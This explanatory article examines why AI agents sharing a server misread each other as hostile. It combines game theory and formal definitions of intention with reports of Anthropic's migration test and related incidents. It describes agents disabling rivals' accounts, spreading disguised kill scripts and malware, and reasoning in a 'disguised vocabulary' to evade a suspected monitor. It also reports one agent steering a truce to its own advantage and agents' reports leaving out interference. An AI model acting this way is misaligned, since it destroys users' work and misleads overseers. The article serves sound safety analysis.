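# Why AI agents may mistake other AI systems for hostile adversaries

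## What does it mean for an AI agent to misread another system as hostile?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps toward a goal someone gave it. Most agents today consist of a large language model and software that runs the model in a loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe the loop as planning how to make progress, acting with the available tools, observing the outcome, and repeating. Some of the outcomes an agent observes are caused by other agents working in the same place. An agent misreads another system as hostile when it concludes that the system set out to obstruct it, when in fact the system was only doing its own task.

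Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up the nightly sales report on a server. The agent rewrites two configuration files and starts a test process. Ten minutes later, both files have their old contents again and the process is gone. Nobody has left a message, and a dozen people and programs share the account that changed the files. A maintenance script may restore those files on a timer, or the operating system may have killed the process because the server ran short of memory. A colleague may have undone the agent's work by hand, a second agent may have orders to keep the server as it was last Friday, or an intruder may be responsible. What the agent does next will depend on which explanation it believes.

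"Believes" and "concludes" are shorthand here. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent plans, they mean it produces outputs people would associate with planning if a human had produced them. In the same sense, an agent concludes that it has an enemy when it says so in its reasoning or acts as if it had one.

### From a setback to an enemy

Getting from a changed file to an enemy takes three steps, and each can fail by itself.

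The agent must first notice interference, which means any effect of one agent's actions that sets back another's task, whatever the reason. It may miss the interference. For example, an agent that finds old contents in a file may decide that its own save failed, write the file again, and do the same ten minutes later. It doesn't suspect an enemy, but to whoever restored the file it looks like a program that keeps overwriting other people's work. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and look for an outside cause when its own bug crashed the process.

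The agent must then attribute the interference to some agent. It fails at this step if it blames a rival for something a timer did, or if it blames the wrong one of several agents. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues describe the related difficulty of telling whose actions caused a good or bad outcome when several agents learn and act in a complex environment. Sometimes no single agent is responsible. For example, if two agents each start a modest process and together use up the memory, the operating system may kill a third agent's process. Reid and colleagues note more generally that some outcomes in a system of several agents have no single point of failure, because they arise from the interaction.

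Last, the agent attributes a purpose. Suppose it has correctly worked out that a second agent stopped its process. The second agent may have meant to obstruct it, or may have been following a rule to stop every process it does not recognise, with obstruction as a side effect. Concluding that the second agent meant to obstruct is a hostile reading. Such a reading is sometimes correct, but it is a misreading if the other agent was pursuing its own task and did not aim to obstruct anyone. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report from Claude developer Anthropic, describes a shared-server test in which agents initially unaware of one another assumed deliberate obstruction, when they needed to recognise that their directives conflicted.

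Another system's purpose is hard to judge because an agent sees only part of the state of its environment, a condition called partial observability. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) defines this formally. A function O(s, i) maps the full state of the world, s, to the part that player i sees, and the player's policy, its rule for choosing actions, takes only that view as input. If two states produce the same view, the policy therefore assigns the same probability to each action in both. For example, a server may look the same to the agent whether a peer or an intruder restored its files. Even a more intelligent agent couldn't detect a difference that is absent from its view. It needs more evidence, such as a log, a reply or a pattern over several hours, and until it has that, it relies on what it already expected of others.

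Theory of mind, the ability to infer and use another's beliefs, goals and intentions, helps the agent use such evidence well. On the sales-report server, the agent might reason that the other agent probably does not know anyone is working there, has instructions to preserve Friday's state, and mistook the edits for a fault. Hammond and colleagues note that understanding and predicting others matters most where agents can communicate little or not at all.

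### How agents came to share a workplace

A co-present agent is another agent acting on the same machine, codebase, market or other shared environment, whether or not the first agent knows of it. When one agent calls another as a tool, it can trace the response to its own request, but co-present agents may affect each other without any request. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) defines multi-agent systems as ones in which agents can interact by changing a shared environment as well as by sending messages, and may each hold information that the others lack.

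Reid and colleagues consulted representatives of online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups that offer agents as a service, and found that as of mid-2026 organisations had more than one agent but seldom connected them by design. They also found that agents working for different people in the same organisation may run into each other through shared documents, calendars or codebases. Since these encounters are unplanned, quite possibly nobody has told either agent to expect them. Anthropic expects such encounters to become much more common, and thinks that interactions between agents could outnumber those that involve people before anyone understands what makes them go well.

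### Two ways of being wrong

An agent that has to judge an unfamiliar system can mistake a peer for an enemy, which starts a conflict that neither side had any reason for. It can also make the opposite error, which leaves the agent and whoever relies on it open to a real attacker.

There is a serious case for preferring the first error. Reid and colleagues hold that in open environments, where no common authority vouches for anyone, agents can no longer tell miscoordination from adversarial behaviour. They recommend treating every counterparty as possibly adversarial, however cooperative it seems at the start, because good behaviour is weak evidence. It accumulates only over several encounters, and an adversary can fake it. This argument is persuasive for an agent that deals with strangers on the internet, but less so for the sales-report server, where one company runs every agent it has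 approved and can know where each came from (Reid and colleagues call this trust by provenance). An unexplained change there is more likely to have come from another of the company's agents.

An agent can distrust other systems without judging any of them hostile. This kind of distrust consists of checks and limits that apply to everyone, such as refusing to follow instructions hidden in another agent's output. The problem begins when an agent goes from thinking that another system could be an attacker to concluding that it is one, and chooses its next action accordingly.

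Simply making agents less suspicious may not work, for a reason Anthropic gives in discussing how agents weigh one another's statements. Some agents believe too much and others dismiss a lone but correct voice, so adjusting an agent's overall level of trust reduces one fault but worsens the other. Anthropic argues that human trust is conditional. Courts, for example, discount testimony from interested parties but still protect a lone witness. The same argument applies to interference. If a developer makes an agent slower to suspect anyone, it will have fewer conflicts with peers but suffer more successful intrusions, unless it also gets better at telling peers from intruders.

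### Greed, fear and the share-or-guard game

How much a misreading matters depends on what the parties want. Hammond and colleagues sort situations by the agents' objectives. In a common-interest game, the agents rank all outcomes identically, like teammates who win a prize together or not at all. (Two agents that each want the same prize for themselves do not qualify.) In a constant-sum game, one side's gain is always the other's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Hammond and colleagues think the vast majority of real strategic interactions are of this kind. Suspicion of the other's aims is always wrong in a common-interest game and always right in a constant-sum game, so a mixed-motive game is the only kind in which the agent has to find out whether suspicion is justified.

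Agents with the same owner can still have mixed motives. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes such motives in systems whose agents pursue distinct but related tasks, where an agent can benefit from improving its own metrics at the organisation's expense.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known mixed-motive game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff to the player choosing the row, and the second is the payoff to the player choosing the column.

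| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have traditional names: the reward for mutual cooperation (R = 3), the temptation to defect on a cooperator (T = 5), the punishment for mutual defection (P = 1) and the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (S = 0). Leibo and colleagues call a game of this form a social dilemma when R is greater than both P and S, 2R is greater than T + S, and players have at least one of two motives for defecting. One is greed (T > R), which means that exploiting a cooperator yields more than cooperating with it. The other is fear (P > S), which means that defecting along with the other player yields more than being the only one to cooperate. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* makes explicit that both words refer to differences between payoffs, not to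 players' feelings. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) measures greed as T − R, which is 2 here, and fear as P − S, which is 1.

When both motives are present, a player's best move in a single round doesn't depend on what it thinks of the other player. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. An agent that cares only about its own payoff would therefore defect in this game whether or not it misread its partner.

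In the share-or-guard game, two agents use one server. Sharing means leaving the other agent's files and processes alone and taking turns with the machine. Guarding means locking files, shutting the other agent out and stopping whatever gets in the way.

| Share-or-guard | Other shares | Other guards |
|---|---|---|
| **Share** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Guard** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both agents share, both finish their work. If only one shares, it gets nothing done, while the other finishes but spends effort on its defences. Greed is no longer a reason to guard, because T − R is 3 − 4 = −1, so an agent that knows the other will share gains nothing by guarding. Fear is still a reason to guard, at 2 − 0 = 2.

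This is a form of the stag hunt, also called the assurance game. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, takes it from a remark of Rousseau's about hunters who can stay at their posts for a deer or run off after a hare. In Skyrms's basic version, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does. Share-or-guard matches his variant, in which a hare hunter does slightly better if the other hunter stays for the deer, because no one else is competing for the hare. The game has two equilibria, or pairs of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone: both share, or both guard. The prisoner's dilemma has only one, mutual defection (*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, 2018). Which equilibrium the players reach in the stag hunt depends on what each expects of the other, and Skyrms concludes that rational players can reach the better one but need some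 trust to do it.

The prisoner's dilemma can become a game like share-or-guard when agents may meet again, as Skyrms shows. For such agents, this answers the objection that real agents face the prisoner's dilemma and that share-or-guard assumes away the hard part. Take the prisoner's dilemma above, with a 60 percent chance of a further round after each one, and let each player choose between always defecting and cooperating until the other defects, then defecting for good. Two conditional cooperators expect 7.5 each. If a constant defector meets a conditional cooperator, the defector expects 6.5 and the cooperator 1.5. Two constant defectors expect 2.5 each. (Skyrms uses slightly different payoffs and gets the same pattern.) Exploiting a cooperator no longer beats cooperating with it, but being the lone cooperator is still the worst result, so a player may still defect out of fear. The argument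 assumes that players recognise each other from one round to the next. That is doubtful in open environments, because an agent without a verified identity can defect and return under another one, as Reid and colleagues point out. Some clashes over a server also don't fit the table. Two agents instructed to install different programs in the same place cannot both finish, even if they trust each other.

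When the share-or-guard game does fit the situation, both errors lower the agent's payoff. Here, an enemy is a player that always guards. If an agent mistakes a sharing peer for an enemy and guards, it gets 3 instead of 4, and the peer gets 0 instead of 4. If it mistakes an enemy for a peer and shares, it gets 0 instead of 2. The agent therefore loses twice as much from misplaced trust as from misplaced suspicion, though misplaced suspicion also makes the innocent peer lose 4. An agent that counts only its own losses should share only if it thinks the probability that the other will share is above two thirds. At even odds, sharing would earn 2 on average and guarding 2.5. Two agents that both want to share, but that each put the chance of the other sharing at 60 percent, will both guard and get 2 each.

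## What happened when AI agents unaware of each other worked on the same machine?

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test that resembles the sales-report server case, except that the agents had conflicting orders from the start. In each episode, researchers started three copies of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). A fourth virtual machine ran a backend, the part of an application that runs on a server out of users' sight, written in the programming language Python. The researchers told one copy to migrate this backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed.

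The copies worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's software that lets a model run commands and edit files. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. Anthropic discusses results for two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and three newer ones, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

A server normally runs only one version of a backend at a time, so at most one of the three agents could finish its task as instructed. Better information couldn't have removed that conflict, but it might have prevented the fight and any damage it caused for the users. All three users presumably wanted a working server, so this was a mixed-motive game. It differs from the share-or-guard game because two of the agents had to give something up however well everyone behaved.

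Anthropic introduces the test by discussing when an agent should stop following an instruction. Someone who asks an agent to buy shoes may not mention a size or budget, but any reasonable assistant knows that both matter. Similarly, a person who asks for a Rust backend probably doesn't want two other projects wrecked to get it, so an agent that discovers those projects has good reason to go back and ask.

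The idea for the test came from behaviour that Anthropic had observed in real deployments, but Anthropic doesn't describe the cases. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary published three days later, objects that the researchers built in both causes of the fight by assigning incompatible tasks and giving the agents root, the administrator rights that let one agent cut off another. The commentary argues that these conditions rarely occur together in normal use, so the test is closer to a stress test. It offers no data on how rare the combination is, but a test that starts from a conflict can't show how often agents will get into one, only how they behave when they do.

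### From discovery to sabotage

The researchers gave the agents no way to message each other, so an agent presumably learned of the others from changes on the server, such as a different version of the backend running where its own had been. Anthropic published fragments of the agents' reasoning. In one, an Opus 4.6 agent assigned to Rust knew that someone had installed a TypeScript version and a watchdog, a small program that checks whether the right version is running. The agent planned to disguise its own version as the TypeScript one so that the watchdog would leave it alone. It knew what its rival was trying to build, which could have suggested that the two simply had incompatible orders, but it planned to use that knowledge to get past the rival's defences.

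The agents completed the first two of the three steps from a setback to an enemy when they noticed interference and traced it to other agents. At the third step, all the models quickly assumed that the others were impeding their work on purpose (whether they were wrong is a separate question). Anthropic doesn't say how long this typically took or how it identified the assumption.

The agents then began to sabotage one another while protecting their own work. They disabled each other's accounts on the server, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped rival processes, and installed malicious code that looked like another agent's. Anthropic describes the result as increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware.

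A script that stops a rival's processes keeps running after the agent that wrote it has turned to other work, or even changed its mind about the rival. To the rival, this looks like a sustained campaign. Disguises also make it harder for agents to tell who attacked them. If the Rust agent writes hostile code that appears to come from the TypeScript agent, the Go agent may retaliate against the TypeScript agent, giving that agent its first real reason to fight. Anthropic doesn't report how often agents blamed the wrong rival.

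Some of the aggression did not depend on seeing the other agents as hostile. In one fragment, a Mythos Preview agent considers removing the administrator rights of the two other accounts. It calls the step very aggressive and "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighs this against the prospect of an endless contest that would leave the server unusable. The agent considers the lockout as the lesser evil, without describing its rivals as enemies. If agents sometimes reason this way, teaching them to judge each other's motives more accurately would prevent only some of the lockouts.

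### How the episodes ended

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four endings. It didn't measure how much of each task got done, so the last column below follows from the set-up and the definitions.

| Ending | Definition | Effect on the three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent shuts the others out of the server | One agent can finish, two can't |
| Passivity | All agents but one refuse to take part any longer | One agent can finish, two have given up |
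| Truce | All agents agree to a resolution, by standing down or by another mechanism | Either nobody finishes until a human decides, or one agent finishes with the others' consent |
| Not settled | None of these within four hours | The conflict is still open |

Mythos 5 ended about 118 of its 120 episodes (98 percent) in a truce. If each episode is independent, the underlying rate in this set-up is between roughly 94 and 99.5 percent, so the high rate wasn't luck. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't settle.

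The only more precise figures for the two older models come from a weak source, Hyrax's *When Agents Fight* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells automated code checks. It puts the share of episodes that ended by force at 61 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and 60 percent for Opus 4.6. Hyrax doesn't explain how it arrived at these figures, and its post attributes a percentage first to the UK AI Security Institute and later to Anthropic. Still, the figures fit Anthropic's account. They would leave about 47 episodes per model for the other three endings, and Anthropic notes that the two models left dozens of episodes unresolved. The difference between 61 and 60 percent is a single episode, too small to be meaningful.

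The newer models, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, were also faster, settling most of their episodes within two hours. But a fast settlement isn't always a good one, because an agent can end a conflict quickly by locking everyone else out. Anthropic warns that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can take forceful actions sooner.

### What the truce rate leaves out

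In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic writes that models of the Mythos class "often" lock out the others before they resolve the conflict productively. If an agent shut out both rivals for an hour, then restored their access and apologised, the episode would count as a truce, just like one in which the agents never fought. The 98 percent figure therefore can't be read as the share of episodes that stayed peaceful. Anthropic marks the reversed lockouts in a chart of individual episodes but doesn't give their number in the text.

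It is debatable how much the reversals should reassure anyone. An agent that gives back control after winning loses an advantage, which is better evidence that its view has changed than an apology from an agent that lost. But an hour without access can do lasting damage on a server that people depend on. An agent disposed to lock others out before investigating would also do this to human colleagues' accounts, and some of its actions would be harder to undo.

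In many of the successful truces, agents recognised that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. They left apologies in text files or in commit messages (the notes that accompany a saved change to code), removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" but that it had behaved badly itself by running a disguised background program.

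These agents did roughly what the shoe example calls for by returning the decision to the people who could make it. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents decided for themselves instead. They agreed to compare the application's performance in each language and keep the version that performed best. The published reasoning of one Rust agent shows that it proposed this because it expected Rust to win. It called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled", looked for measures that the others would accept as fair, and reminded itself not to be seen choosing them in its own favor. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded the codebase and abandoned what their users had asked for.

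The Rust agent largely determined the result by choosing performance as the criterion, and it knew this but didn't say so. Performance is only one reason to prefer a language. A company may want TypeScript because its staff can maintain it, and a speed test can't settle whether that matters more. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the agent falsified a measurement.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* concludes that the truce succeeded but the delegation failed, because two of the three users lost what they had asked for in an agreement among the agents. But the instructions were incompatible, so a human referee would also have had to disappoint at least two users. The remaining objection is that the agents made the choice before the users learned there was one. Two users ended up with a Rust backend and no work from their own agent, just as they would have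 if the Rust agent had locked the others out. The contest was still better than a lockout in that it spared the server further sabotage and the losing agents accepted it.

### Why some models made peace and others didn't

Anthropic suspects that two things help agents settle such conflicts on their own. The first is what it calls thoughtfulness, which is close to theory of mind. A thoughtful model consistently considers what the others think, can foresee how they will react, and uses this when choosing its own actions. Anthropic attributes the worst behaviour in the test to a lack of thoughtfulness. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider the others' goals, so they kept escalating for the sake of their instructions.

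The second is knowing when to stop and defer. Developers want agents to make important decisions and carry out tasks unsupervised, but also to halt or turn to a human when a situation is ambiguous. These aims are in tension because an agent that can resolve more obstacles alone has fewer occasions to ask. Anthropic calls autonomy "dual-use" for this reason and considers the right balance an open question.

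An agent can anticipate how others will react and still not leave decisions to the users. The Rust agent that proposed the contest designed its offer around what the other agents would accept, but then took the decision away from the users. An agent can also use foresight to attack, as the Opus 4.6 agent did when it planned its disguise around how it expected its rival's watchdog to react. So a model that gets better at modelling others will not automatically become more peaceful. Anthropic's own results for the Mythos models, which included early lockouts, also suggest this.

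The evidence for the first part of the explanation is mainly the difference between older and newer models, which could have other causes, such as training. In a LessWrong post that links to Anthropic's study, the writer wonders whether Mythos 5's truces emerged on their own or whether the company deliberately trains for cooperation. Training can change how a model treats its rivals. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that Claude models lied, formed cartels and threatened competitors in a simulated business contest after Anthropic had trained them, among other things, to resist adversarial agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. A model can therefore become more or less belligerent without any change in how well it understands others.

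Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, puts more weight on overeagerness. He expects that as developers train agents more aggressively with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, smaller and smaller mistakes in a set-up will cause conflict, even where the agents are supposed to cooperate. On this account, how hard an agent pushes toward its goal matters more than its opinion of the other agents. The Mythos Preview agent that considered locking out "real colleagues" fits this account well. But all five models quickly assumed they were being obstructed deliberately, which fits the other account better, since an agent can be overeager without believing anything false about its rivals.

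Anthropic doesn't report a control condition in which the researchers tell the agents at the start about each other and their conflicting orders. This would show whether the agents fought mainly because they didn't know about each other or because of the conflicting orders and their drive to complete them. Replacing the rivals with a harmless timer that restores the old backend every ten minutes would show whether agents see an enemy where there is no other agent. Anthropic also doesn't report what happens when the agents lack administrator rights. As *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* notes, it has released neither a formal paper nor its code, so outsiders can't easily run these variations on the original set-up.

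In one experiment from the same study, the agents did know of each other, but it differs in too many ways to serve as the control. Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic reports a great deal of bad coordination but no sabotage. In swarms of 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests (proposals to add a change to the common code), many of which conflicted and were then abandoned. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their proposals accepted, but only because each agent kept almost entirely to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still had a high rate of accepted changes. The lack of sabotage in these swarms could be due to the agents' knowledge of each other, their common goal, or their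 ability to talk.

Using identical copies also makes the results harder to interpret. Elsewhere in the study, 18 of 30 agents that started work together gave a branch of their code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, all the agents settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which lowered their overall rewards. If one copy tends to read interference as hostile, the other two probably do too, and three suspicious agents will escalate faster than one suspicious agent and two patient ones. Similarly, a Mythos 5 agent that proposes a truce is proposing it to two copies of itself, which are likely to find the same terms reasonable. Anthropic expects real agents to vary more than its test subjects and points out that they presumably won't all be Claude models. The 98 percent figure may therefore overstate how often Mythos 5 would make peace with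 another developer's agent, which no one has reported testing.

Agents that find each other unexpectedly sometimes cooperate instead of fighting. Anderson compares the migration test with a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity evaluation, set up a hidden message board and attacked the company Hugging Face together. Those agents had the same goal and seem to have looked for one another mainly when they got stuck. Each could gain from the others' discoveries, whereas every agent in the migration test risked losing its place on the server.

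### The agents that fought by accident

Two months before the study, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, described an unplanned fight between AI agents. (A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model and the tests it has run on it.) Anthropic found the fight through an automated system that reviews records of most of the model's use inside the company. In what Anthropic called "multiagent turf wars", agents in one workspace killed each other's processes and defended their own. Anthropic had observed one instance, which involved many agents.

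The agents were assigned mathematics problems. Because of a fault in the software that launched them, some started in the same working directory, where they shared files, tools and a limit on how many requests they could send. Many of them killed the agents they shared these resources with. To avoid being killed themselves, some started new processes under disguised names or launched processes that they called decoys, and some wrote background scripts to stop duplicates of their own process.

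Some agents instead assumed that an automated guardrail was reading their reasoning and killing their processes whenever certain keywords appeared, so they decided to reason in what they called a "disguised vocabulary". Anthropic states that their assumption was incorrect.

This mistake occurs a step earlier than the one in the migration test. These agents noticed the interference but attributed it to a safety control when other agents were responsible. The error can do its own harm, because an agent that suspects a guardrail may hide from the people who run it rather than from a rival. Here, the agents tried to make their reasoning harder to monitor because they had misjudged why their processes kept dying. The monitoring still caught them, and Anthropic reports no sign of long-term strategic evasion of oversight in the records it monitored.

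The case also partly answers the objection that the migration test was artificial, because nobody had given the mathematics agents incompatible goals. They could all have finished their proofs in separate directories, and they competed only for the means to do their work. Another experiment in the August study shows that shared limits can create this kind of trouble even without an attack. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. Each agent repeated its requests up to 30 times a second to get its own jobs through. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. An agent would see almost all of its requests fail, even though no other agent wanted it to fail.

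The June case could be the deployment behaviour that inspired the August test, since Anthropic uses the phrase "turf war" for both, but the company doesn't say so. Nor does it report whether the mathematics agents considered their neighbours hostile. An agent that writes a script to stop duplicates may see them as leftover copies of itself that waste resources, and so believe it is cleaning up rather than attacking anyone, though the neighbours would lose their processes either way.

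Anthropic calls such fights very rare. It found various attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored, and agents killing each other's processes were rarer still. But most of the monitored outputs probably came from agents that had no neighbours to fight. The rate of fights per accidental encounter would be more useful, but Anthropic doesn't say how many encounters there were. The monitoring may also miss cases. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) points to evaluations in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic didn't notice until a large review prompted by events at OpenAI.

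Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, which thezvi discusses, covers events up to 15 July and rates the risk from misaligned models as low. That rating offers little guidance on conflicts between agents on the same machine, because the relevant part of the report, as thezvi describes it, concerns catastrophic harm that a model causes on purpose and explicitly excludes honest mistakes. An agent that stops another agent's work because it has misunderstood the situation would mostly fall outside that category, however much damage it did.

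## Were those agents mistaken about each other?

Only one of the three languages could run on the server, so each agent in the migration test really was an obstacle to the other two. The agents may have understood their situation correctly. Seemant Sehgal, head of the security company BreachLock, takes roughly this view in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*. He says conflict is foreseeable once autonomous systems have competing objectives and the means to act. He offers no evidence beyond the test, but this argument needs little, if any, more.

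Anthropic reports that the agents assumed the others were impeding them on purpose. Even if the others did impede them, that alone wouldn't show the assumption was correct. Someone who takes the last parking space keeps the next driver from parking, usually without wanting to. Whether the agents were mistaken depends on what counts as obstructing someone on purpose.

### A test for purpose

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from a rough rule for intention that they show is not quite right. Under this rule, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. Suppose a man plants a bomb to kill two people, and either death alone would be reason enough for him. He would still plant it if it could not kill the first victim, or if it could not kill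 the second, so the rule implies that he intended neither death.

A repaired version appears in Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Let a be what the agent did, a′ something it could have done instead, and U the payoff it expects given its own beliefs. The agent intended outcome o if

U(a) ≤ U(a′, with o guaranteed).

An agent intended an outcome if it would have had no reason to prefer its action had that outcome been certain anyway. If several outcomes together supplied the reason, the agent intended all of them, provided that guaranteeing a smaller set would not have removed the reason. The bomber, for example, would stay at home if both deaths were guaranteed. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still want to start the fire if the car were certain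 to burn anyway, but not if the insurance money were certain to arrive anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, even though he knew the car would burn.

The same test applies to an overwrite on the server. Suppose the Rust agent assigns a value of 10 to a running Rust backend and −1 to the work of installing it, and doesn't care what happens to the Go version. Installing Rust is then worth 9 to it. Leaving the server alone would be worth 0 even if the Go version were certain to disappear anyway, so the agent did not install Rust in order to remove Go. But if a Rust backend were certain to be running anyway, leaving the server alone would be worth 10, which is more than 9, so the agent intended to get Rust running and the Go agent's loss was a side effect.

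The case that the agents were mistaken about each other is even stronger if the agent that made the first overwrite did not know of any other agent. Ward and colleagues prove that, under their definition of intention, an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in the agent's own picture of the world. An agent whose picture includes no other agents therefore cannot have intended to obstruct one.

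The result is different if the Rust agent knows that the Go agent will replace the Rust backend unless the Go agent loses its account. Disabling the account subtracts 1 from the Rust agent's payoff but saves a backend worth 10, for a total of 9. If an administrator were certain to suspend the account anyway, the Rust agent would get 10 by doing nothing. It therefore disabled the account in order to lock the Go agent out. The definition counts means as intended, so the lockout was intentional even if its only purpose was to keep Rust running. Similarly, a robot that resists being switched off only so that it can fetch coffee intends to resist.

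An overwrite by an agent that has already learned about the Go project falls between these two cases. By the calculation above, the damage to Go is still a side effect, like Alice's car. But Ward and colleagues mention a looser legal notion, indirect intent, which also covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. An agent that interprets a knowing overwrite as deliberate obstruction is wrong under the strict definition but arguably right under the looser one.

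The incompatible-goals objection can also return in a sharper form, because what an agent counts as intending depends on how one describes the outcomes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a loop, where hitting one person will stop it. The bystander intended the collision but not the death if one models them as separate outcomes. If one models only the death, then the death is what stops the trolley, and he intended it. Similarly, if one records only which language is live on the server, installing Rust and removing Go are a single event, and whoever intends the first intends the second.

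Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the merged description suits someone who cannot imagine one event without the other. That may well be true of an agent that knows about the Go project and knows that only one backend can be live, so the objection has some force against knowing overwrites. It has no force against the first overwrite, which was made in ignorance, because an agent's world model cannot include a task the agent has never heard of, whichever variables we choose.

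### How a false reading comes true

Suppose the Rust agent replaces the Go backend without knowing that anyone is working on it. The Go agent wrongly concludes that somebody is blocking it on purpose and writes a script that kills the Rust process every few seconds. The Rust agent sees its process die repeatedly and correctly concludes that somebody wants to stop it, so it disables the Go agent's account. The Go agent's belief that somebody on the server wants to stop it is now true, because its script provoked the Rust agent.

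The Go agent won't learn of its mistake from later events, because the kill script, the lockout and whatever follows all support the hostile reading. Only the record of the first few minutes counts against that reading. An agent that wants to end the fight has to give up the explanation that best fits the latest evidence for one that fits the earliest. The agents that reached a truce in Anthropic's test seem to have done this when they attributed the conflict to conflicting directives. They were right about how it began, although the sabotage was deliberate by then.

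Whether an agent was mistaken thus depends on when it came to believe another was hostile. Anthropic says this happened "quickly", which suggests that many of these beliefs formed before there was much to retaliate against. Those early beliefs were probably false, but nobody can say how many there were without knowing when they formed.

### Agents that interfere without suspecting anyone

Even when an agent has a false belief about another, that belief may not have caused the conflict. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do when a running task is already using a resource they need. In each of 268 cases, the researchers set up a task that occupied a resource such as a network port, a lock file, a graphics processor or a meeting room. They then gave an agent a job that needed the same resource, along with enough privileges to stop the task. Across 17 models from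 six families, the agents deliberately interfered with the existing task in 57.1 percent of judged runs. One GPT-5.5 agent, asked to start a training job, killed a live process that was using the graphics processor and reported only that training was running.

Nothing was attacking the agents in these cases. They interfered with the other task in 68.5 percent of the runs in which they explicitly recognised the conflict and 36.1 percent of the others, so they usually didn't interfere because they had overlooked it. (A language model made these judgements, and a manual check of 50 sampled cases found it 98 percent accurate on whether interference was deliberate.) By the definition above, an agent that kills a process to free a processor intends to take the processor but not to ruin anyone's work.

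The rate also varied with the kind of conflict. It was 84 percent when two tasks claimed the same name, path or port, which only one could have, and 27.3 percent when they just slowed each other down. Plain rivalry would produce this gap, and the migration test resembles the first kind of conflict. But only one task can hold a lock at a time too, and the rate for locks was 52.5 percent, so exclusivity can't be the whole explanation.

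*ClashBench* measures whether agents recognise a conflict and interfere, but not what they think the other task is for. It shows that agents will readily wreck another task just because it is in the way. The agents in the migration test might have done the same even if they had understood each other accurately. They were probably wrong at first to see each other as hostile, but that mistake may not have caused the sabotage.

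### Can the agents' written reasoning be trusted?

Anthropic's published evidence of what its agents believed is mostly fragments of their written reasoning. A model writes this reasoning before it acts, but the reasons it gives may not be what actually caused the action. An agent could have learned in training to kill competing processes and then written down a plausible motive.

Agents' descriptions of their own conduct can mislead. In one *ClashBench* run, an agent deleted a lock file that another process was using and described this as clearing the file to try again. In 31.9 percent of the successful takeovers that Xie and colleagues audited, the agent's final message mentioned neither the conflict nor what it had done about it. These messages were reports to users, so they don't prove that agents' private reasoning is equally selective, but they are a reason to treat that reasoning with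 caution.

Some of the actions in Anthropic's test support the reasoning. One Opus 4.8 agent gave its kill script a new random name each time it deployed it and disguised it as a system health monitor, so that a rival's search would miss it. These steps had little point unless the agent expected someone to hunt for the script. But an agent can expect opposition without thinking it malicious, and the opposition may have been real by that stage.

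Ward and colleagues propose studying an agent's purpose by fixing an outcome in advance and seeing whether its behaviour changes, rather than relying on its stated reasons. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the message added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, which suggests that its aim had been to get the user to seek help. On the server, researchers could tell an agent that its rival has been withdrawn. If the agent then deletes its kill script, the script was there to stop the rival.

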